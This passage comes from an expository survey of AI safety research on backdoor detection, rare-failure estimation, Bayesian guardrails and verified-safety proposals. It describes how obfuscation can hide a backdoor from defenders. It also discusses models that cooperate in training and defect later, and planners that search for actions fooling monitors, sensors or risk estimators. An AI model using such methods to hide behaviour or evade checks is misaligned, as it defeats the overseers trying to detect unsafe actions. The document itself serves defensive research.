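Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a related, exactly defined problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In a four-step game, an attacker plants a backdoor in a function that outputs 0 or 1, and a defender tries to recognise the input that triggers it.

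1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the original with another function from the class. The new function must give the opposite answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function and a random input, or the altered function and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

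The defender can examine the function's full description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it might make the two cases look identical. A class is *defendable* if some defender wins nearly every time when ε is small enough. The table lists the paper's results, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Setting | Result | Status |
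|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing time | Defence works if ε is small relative to the complexity of the class | Proved |
| Functions that a program can efficiently learn from examples | An efficient defence exists | Proved |
| Small decision trees, with all inputs equally likely | Defence takes about as long as running the tree once | Proved |
| Some functions that are easy to run but hard to learn | An efficient defence exists | Proved if programs can consult a shared random function, otherwise conjectured |
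| All circuits of polynomial size | No efficient defence exists | Proved under cryptographic assumptions |
| Shallow circuits | Unknown | Open |

With unlimited time, the defender can train many new functions, each on a small random sample of the suspect function's answers. If most of them disagree with the suspect function on an input, the defender rejects that input. If the attacker changed the answers to one input in a million and each sample contains 1,000 inputs, a sample has only about a 0.1% chance of including a changed answer, so most of the new functions learn the original behaviour.

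The best defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to ε times the *VC dimension* of the function class, which is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. The chance is at most 50%, because the defender can always guess.

The defence for decision trees requires no training. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the answer. The defender counts the tests. For example, suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change its answer on at most one input in a trillion. To single out so few inputs, the original and altered trees must together apply at least 40 tests to the trigger. A random input reaches a leaf after 20 or more tests less than 0.1% of the time, so the original tree almost always applies fewer than 20 to a random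 trigger. The altered tree must then apply more than 20, and the defender rejects any input that takes more than 20.

This defence is close to what the Alignment Research Center wants for predictors, because it examines how the function reached its answer. But each step in a backdoor can look ordinary on its own. Thomas Read found a logical formula that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input, even though every operation receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. A defender who looked for unusual activity at each operation would miss the backdoor, but rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes it.

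### When obfuscation defeats the defender

For circuits in general, the attacker can win by obfuscating the code. They start with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. They flip its answer on the trigger and remove from the key the information that would reveal the original answer. Finally, they run the code through an *indistinguishability obfuscator*, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. An efficient defender can then do little better than guess.

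An efficient discriminator exists in this case, since a very short program could compare each input with the trigger, but the defender can't find that program by studying the scrambled code. This is a precise example of Christiano's second doubt. A proof that safe and unsafe plans are distinguishable would be of limited use if nobody could find the procedure that distinguishes them.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. They think a trained network is much more likely to be obfuscated in some looser sense, since networks are already hard to reverse-engineer. But developers can observe the whole training process, which gives them information that the defender in the game lacks. A defender who had the attacker's original key could recompute the correct answer and detect the change immediately.

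The positive results are also hard to apply to AI. The researchers use backdoors as an analogy for a system that cooperates in training and stops cooperating later. No random draw determines when such a system misbehaves, so defences that rely on one may fail. Retraining is a doubtful remedy too, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour.

### Explanations for unlikely facts

Researchers have also asked whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for the cause.

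The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which transform a string of 3n bits in a way that one can always undo. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too, so one would expect about 1,000 such cases. If the outputs were truly random, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

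Some circuits do have this property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such structure, and that a short explanation can point it out. More exactly, there is an efficient verifier that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, and it meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that has the property, the verifier accepts some explanation of reasonable length.
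- For 99% of random circuits, it accepts no explanation at all.

Requiring 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The looser requirement lets the verifier accept some circuits that seem likely to have the property but don't. The organisation suspects that nobody could prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true.

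*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that a plausible extra assumption would strengthen the conjecture. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a similar coincidence for neural networks, in which none of a set of inputs makes all the network's outputs negative. This would be surprising only if the network's responses to different inputs were nearly independent. With ReLU, a common activation function, the responses become more alike as a random network gets deeper. They prove that the responses of sufficiently wide random networks become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its output averages zero for normally distributed inputs. ReLU meets this condition if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output.

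Their theorem is about random networks and does not prove or disprove the conjecture. They think that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that some may exist inside AI models.

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that explanations exist, and developers would still have to find them. The conjecture is also about a property of a whole circuit, but detecting tampering requires explaining the forecast for a single plan.

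### Progress since 2025

The Alignment Research Center has since changed its immediate goal. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs, with the same amount of computation. In a stronger version of the claim, finding the explanation takes about as long as training the network. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure, but nobody has defined the term formally.

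The Alignment Research Center's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for wide networks with random weights, its estimation method is more accurate than sampling and never runs the network. The researchers regard this as an early step and expect trained networks to be much harder.

Researchers have made less progress on recognising when a good result came about for the wrong reason. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has managed to turn the hope of doing this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold. The researcher thinks developers will have to record a network's structure as training adds it, because an obfuscated network could defeat any attempt to analyse its finished weights.

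Christiano returned to lead the organisation in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he considers it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them. He gives about a 10% chance that the organisation will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. His earlier 20% estimate was for a different claim, that a particular kind of conjecture is true and sufficient.

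### Impossible in general, difficult in practice

General methods also have limits in cases that don't involve backdoors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering harmful prompts and responses can be computationally intractable.

Such theorems usually show that no efficient method works in every case, but many individual cases may still be easy. For example, no known method quickly factors every large number on an ordinary computer, but half of all whole numbers are even, so 2 is a factor. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that hardness results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify, though they limit the prospects for a general procedure.

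Some of these results also concern a harder task than the one a planner's owner faces. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a hardness argument about predicting, from access to a model, every input on which a hidden objective makes it unsafe. The vault's owner needs to judge only the plan the planner has proposed, and can reject it if in doubt.

A problem can be difficult in practice even when no theorem makes it impossible. None of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested worked well on every model and task, even though nobody had tried to obfuscate the models.

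Even a discriminator that recognises nearly all tampering plans may not be enough, because a planner that keeps adjusting its plans until one passes can end up with a tampering plan that the discriminator misses.

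## Estimating and bounding the risk that remains

Even if every discriminator misses some unsafe actions, developers can try to estimate how often a discriminator misses them or prove an upper limit on that rate. For a planner, the estimate or limit is useful only if it still holds when the planner searches hard for actions that pass the discriminator.

### What a clean audit shows

Suppose developers draw 10,000 actions at random from those that pass the check, investigate each one thoroughly and find none unsafe. If the unsafe share is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the unsafe share is below about 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of actions investigated.

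The selection risk can be far higher if unsafe actions always get the highest scores, as in the two-response example by Wachi and colleagues. If 0.03% of passing actions are unsafe, a planner that takes the best of 10,000 passing candidates would then pick an unsafe one 95% of the time, because the chance that all 10,000 are safe is 5%.

To show that the risk is below 1% even in this worst case, developers would need about 300 clean audits for each candidate the planner compares. For 10,000 candidates, that is three million audits.

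Auditing the planner's final choices takes much less work. If developers run the full search on 300 randomly chosen tasks and find that all 300 chosen actions are safe, they can say with 95% confidence that the selection risk on such tasks is below 1%, regardless of how the scores work. But the result applies only to that planner at that search strength. If they double the number of candidates or change the check, they have to repeat the audit.

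Both kinds of audit depend on auditors who can recognise unsafe actions. If the auditors miss half of them at random, the limit of 0.03% rises to 0.06%. If a plan gets past the auditors as well as the check, the audit gives no information about plans of that kind.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines similar limits for guardrails, programs that block an AI agent's dangerous actions before they take effect. Developers can calibrate a guardrail on labelled examples and get a guarantee from a finite sample, as long as the agent's proposed actions keep coming from the same distribution, though in some cases the guardrail can meet the guarantee only by blocking everything. Once blocking changes what the agent proposes next, scores from earlier runs may no longer show how the guardrail will perform. Ray also finds that calibration on harmless cases does not by itself carry over to attacks.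 An audit therefore doesn't protect against a search for a check's errors unless the auditors examine what the search finds.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Random testing is impractical for failures as rare as one in a billion inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs.

Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two or four layers. Each model read random text from a specified distribution and output the token (a word or part of a word) that it rated most likely to come next. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular rare token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but each estimation method could use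 only 65,536 runs.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose that only one input causes the output, and that its probability is one in a billion in the original distribution and one in 1,000 in the new one. It should turn up about 66 times in 65,536 draws from the new distribution. Each occurrence counts as only a millionth of a hit, because the input is a million times more common than in the original distribution. The average over all draws is then about one in a billion, which matches the output's original probability.

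*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability of an output without having to find an input that causes it. The better of the two versions that Wu and Hilton tested records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the rare token. This gives the right answer only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

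Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by this version of extrapolation. The other version, which fitted a normal distribution, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the output. Their example is SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but treating the function as random gives an easy estimate of that output's probability.

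Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise how the earlier study scored the methods. That study's measure of error was undefined for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gives for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that handles zeros and lets developers choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

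Parulekar and Liu also adapt a method that reaches a rare event in stages, which Webb and colleagues had applied to image classifiers. If one case in ten gets through each stage, nine stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu run the stages on activations instead of inputs. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, their method beat the earlier extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The earlier method can do better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

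All these estimates apply to a stated distribution of inputs. Some planners, such as certain quantilizers, guarantee that no action becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was in that distribution. If the true probability of an unsafe action was one in a billion, that planner's risk is at most one in a million. Without this limit, a search can select the rare unsafe actions, and the estimate no longer bounds the risk.

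Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might meet in use, and then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. The estimate would have to be accurate at extremely small probabilities, and developers would need a formal test for the bad behaviour. One test they mention is asking GPT-4 whether a program contains bugs, but the estimate would then leave out any bug that GPT-4 missed. Similarly, an estimate for the SmartVault would leave out any theft that fools the test for theft.

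Another proposed use is to train a model so that the estimated probability of bad behaviour falls. This training also puts pressure on the estimator, since the model could lower the estimate without behaving better.

### Forecasts from smaller tests

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only safe responses so far may still have a small elicitation probability, and most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

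The largest elicitation probabilities grow fairly regularly as the number of queries rises. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In many of Jones and colleagues' tests, −ln Q(n) fell roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplied −ln Q(n) by about the same factor. They fit this relationship to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In this invented example, the factor for each tenfold increase is two-thirds.

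| Queries (n) | Elicitation probability of the top query in n | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | about 6.5% | Forecast |

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to draw out harmful instructions. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results.

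They also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

This method accounts for the worst case getting worse as the number of attempts grows, which the rule of thumb for audits does not. It could therefore suit a planner that draws more candidates from an unchanged distribution, if the pattern in the tail continues. It gives no guarantee for a planner that learns from earlier candidates. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution, and they point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model's responses. Developers could search for bad behaviour themselves during testing, but this search can miss failures if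 it explores the wrong kind of input.

### Bounding harm over plausible theories

A guardrail could instead estimate the harm of each proposed action and block the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate depends on which theory of the world is correct. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones, an action that is safe enough under the most pessimistic theory is also safe enough under the correct one.

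The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest harm estimate among the plausible theories.

For example, suppose that four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and that the chance that an action causes harm under these theories is 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 60%, respectively.

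| Rule | Theories used | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Average weighted by probability | 4 | 1.6% |
| α = 0.05 | 3 | 2% |
| α = 0.01 | 4 | 60% |

A guardrail that blocks actions above 5% would allow this one under the first three rules and block it under the last.

Let P be the prior probability of the true theory. According to Proposition 4.5 in the paper, if α is less than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate is never below the true chance of harm. This holds because data generated by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never falls below δ × P, so the true theory always remains among the plausible ones.

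The theorem covers every action at every moment. The allowance δ is the chance that the data are misleading from the start, so it does not grow with the number of actions. If the data are not misleading, a planner can search a billion actions without finding one whose true risk exceeds the guardrail's estimate, provided that the calculation is exact and the theorem's assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero. If that prior is one in a million and δ is 5%, α has to be below one in 20 million. A theory with a probability of one in ten million could then block an action by itself, and so many theories could do this that the guardrail might block nearly everything.

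Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simple game with ten actions and up to 25 turns. The agent tried to earn high rewards, but a reward above a fixed level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At that setting, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and when it overestimated risk, the action was usually a less dangerous one.

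The risk limit for each action also has to be much lower than the overall risk people would accept. A guardrail that used the true theory still allowed many explosions when it permitted a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The approach offers some protection against sensor tampering. One theory might predict whether harm *occurs*, and another whether the sensors *record* harm. While the sensors work, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. An average over theories could give too much weight to the second. But with a small enough α, both theories very probably remain plausible until the first failure, and the guardrail uses the more pessimistic one. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. However, the guardrail still has to include a theory that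 correctly predicts tampering, and developers don't know how to guarantee that.

A real guardrail would also have to approximate these calculations, probably with a neural network. With an approximate risk estimator, a strong search could find actions whose harm the estimator greatly underestimates, and the theorem would no longer apply. One open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

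### Later Bayesian designs

*Scientist AI* is a proposal for a predictor that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using one as a guardrail for other AI systems, with existing language models filling the role in the short term. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether training might accidentally produce a predictor that hides harm in order to bring it about. They prove this bound:

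chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

One way to bound the risk is to group possible predictors by how well they do in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

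The bound is only as reliable as the values of C and R, which the paper supports mainly by argument. R should be small because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a disaster. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. As with other counting arguments, the conclusion depends heavily on the claim that training does not favour the dangerous cases.

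This bound does not cover a planner that looks for the predictor's honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude such mistakes, as well as adversarial questions. They also say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a predictor might have information it cannot put into words.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) build pessimism into the planner. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. When its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is 1,999, a 0.1% chance of a permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

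They prove that if L is large enough for a given event, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. In this idealised setting, the guarantee holds even though the agent searches hard for the highest expected reward.

However, no computer can run the agent exactly, and the mentors must be safe themselves. The agent also avoids harmless novelty, so it might never reach results that need more skill than its mentors have. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the restriction, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

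Tests of simpler guardrails suggest that adding predictions is not enough to make agents safe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a world model's predictions more influence over an agent did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the strictest use of predictions could reduce the number of tasks the agent completed and cost substantially more to run.

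### Proofs about a model of the world

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

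For example, suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a person. Its world model might include the assumption that the robot can always stop within two metres, and a verifier could use this to prove that a certain speed rule prevents collisions. If oil on the floor lengthens the stopping distance to three metres, the robot may hit someone even though the proof is still valid.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, when danger depends on what a program does, no guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. A verifier can still block every dangerous program by allowing only those it can prove safe, but it will then reject some safe programs, whatever its design.

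Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that we have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not see it as a substitute for other safety work.

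In reply to Dickson, Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the programme doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. According to the position paper, a world model doesn't need to be complete, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, allow for more possibilities than can occur. The robot's model could allow for stopping distances of up to five metres, which would cover the oily floor but make the robot slower.

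These replies answer the charge that the programme promises certainty. But a limit on the probability of harm also depends on a model, and the replies don't show that a suitable one is available for harder cases. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could allow for everything that human psychology might do. A verifier would need to do this to show that an AI system won't manipulate people.

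So far, researchers have demonstrated much narrower results. Verifiers can prove properties of software and of small networks. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which agents learned world models with a measurable error and improved their behaviour with a safety guarantee. Its goal for future work is a general system that learns and verifies its own world model. Within a year of the position paper, one supporter of the programme conceded that the programme had no compelling demonstrations yet, and pointed to funded projects that should serve as tests.

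A valid proof covers every action in the world model, so no search within the model can find an exception. The danger comes from differences between the model and the world. Suppose a proof limits the risk to one in a million wherever the model is correct, and the model is wrong about 1% of ordinary actions. The risk for an ordinary action is then at most about 1%. But if the actions the model gets wrong also look most rewarding, a planner may choose them nearly every time. The guarantee holds under this search only if the outcomes the model allows include what really happens after every action the planner can reach. A low average error on test cases does not establish this, just as it does not establish a limit on a score's error.
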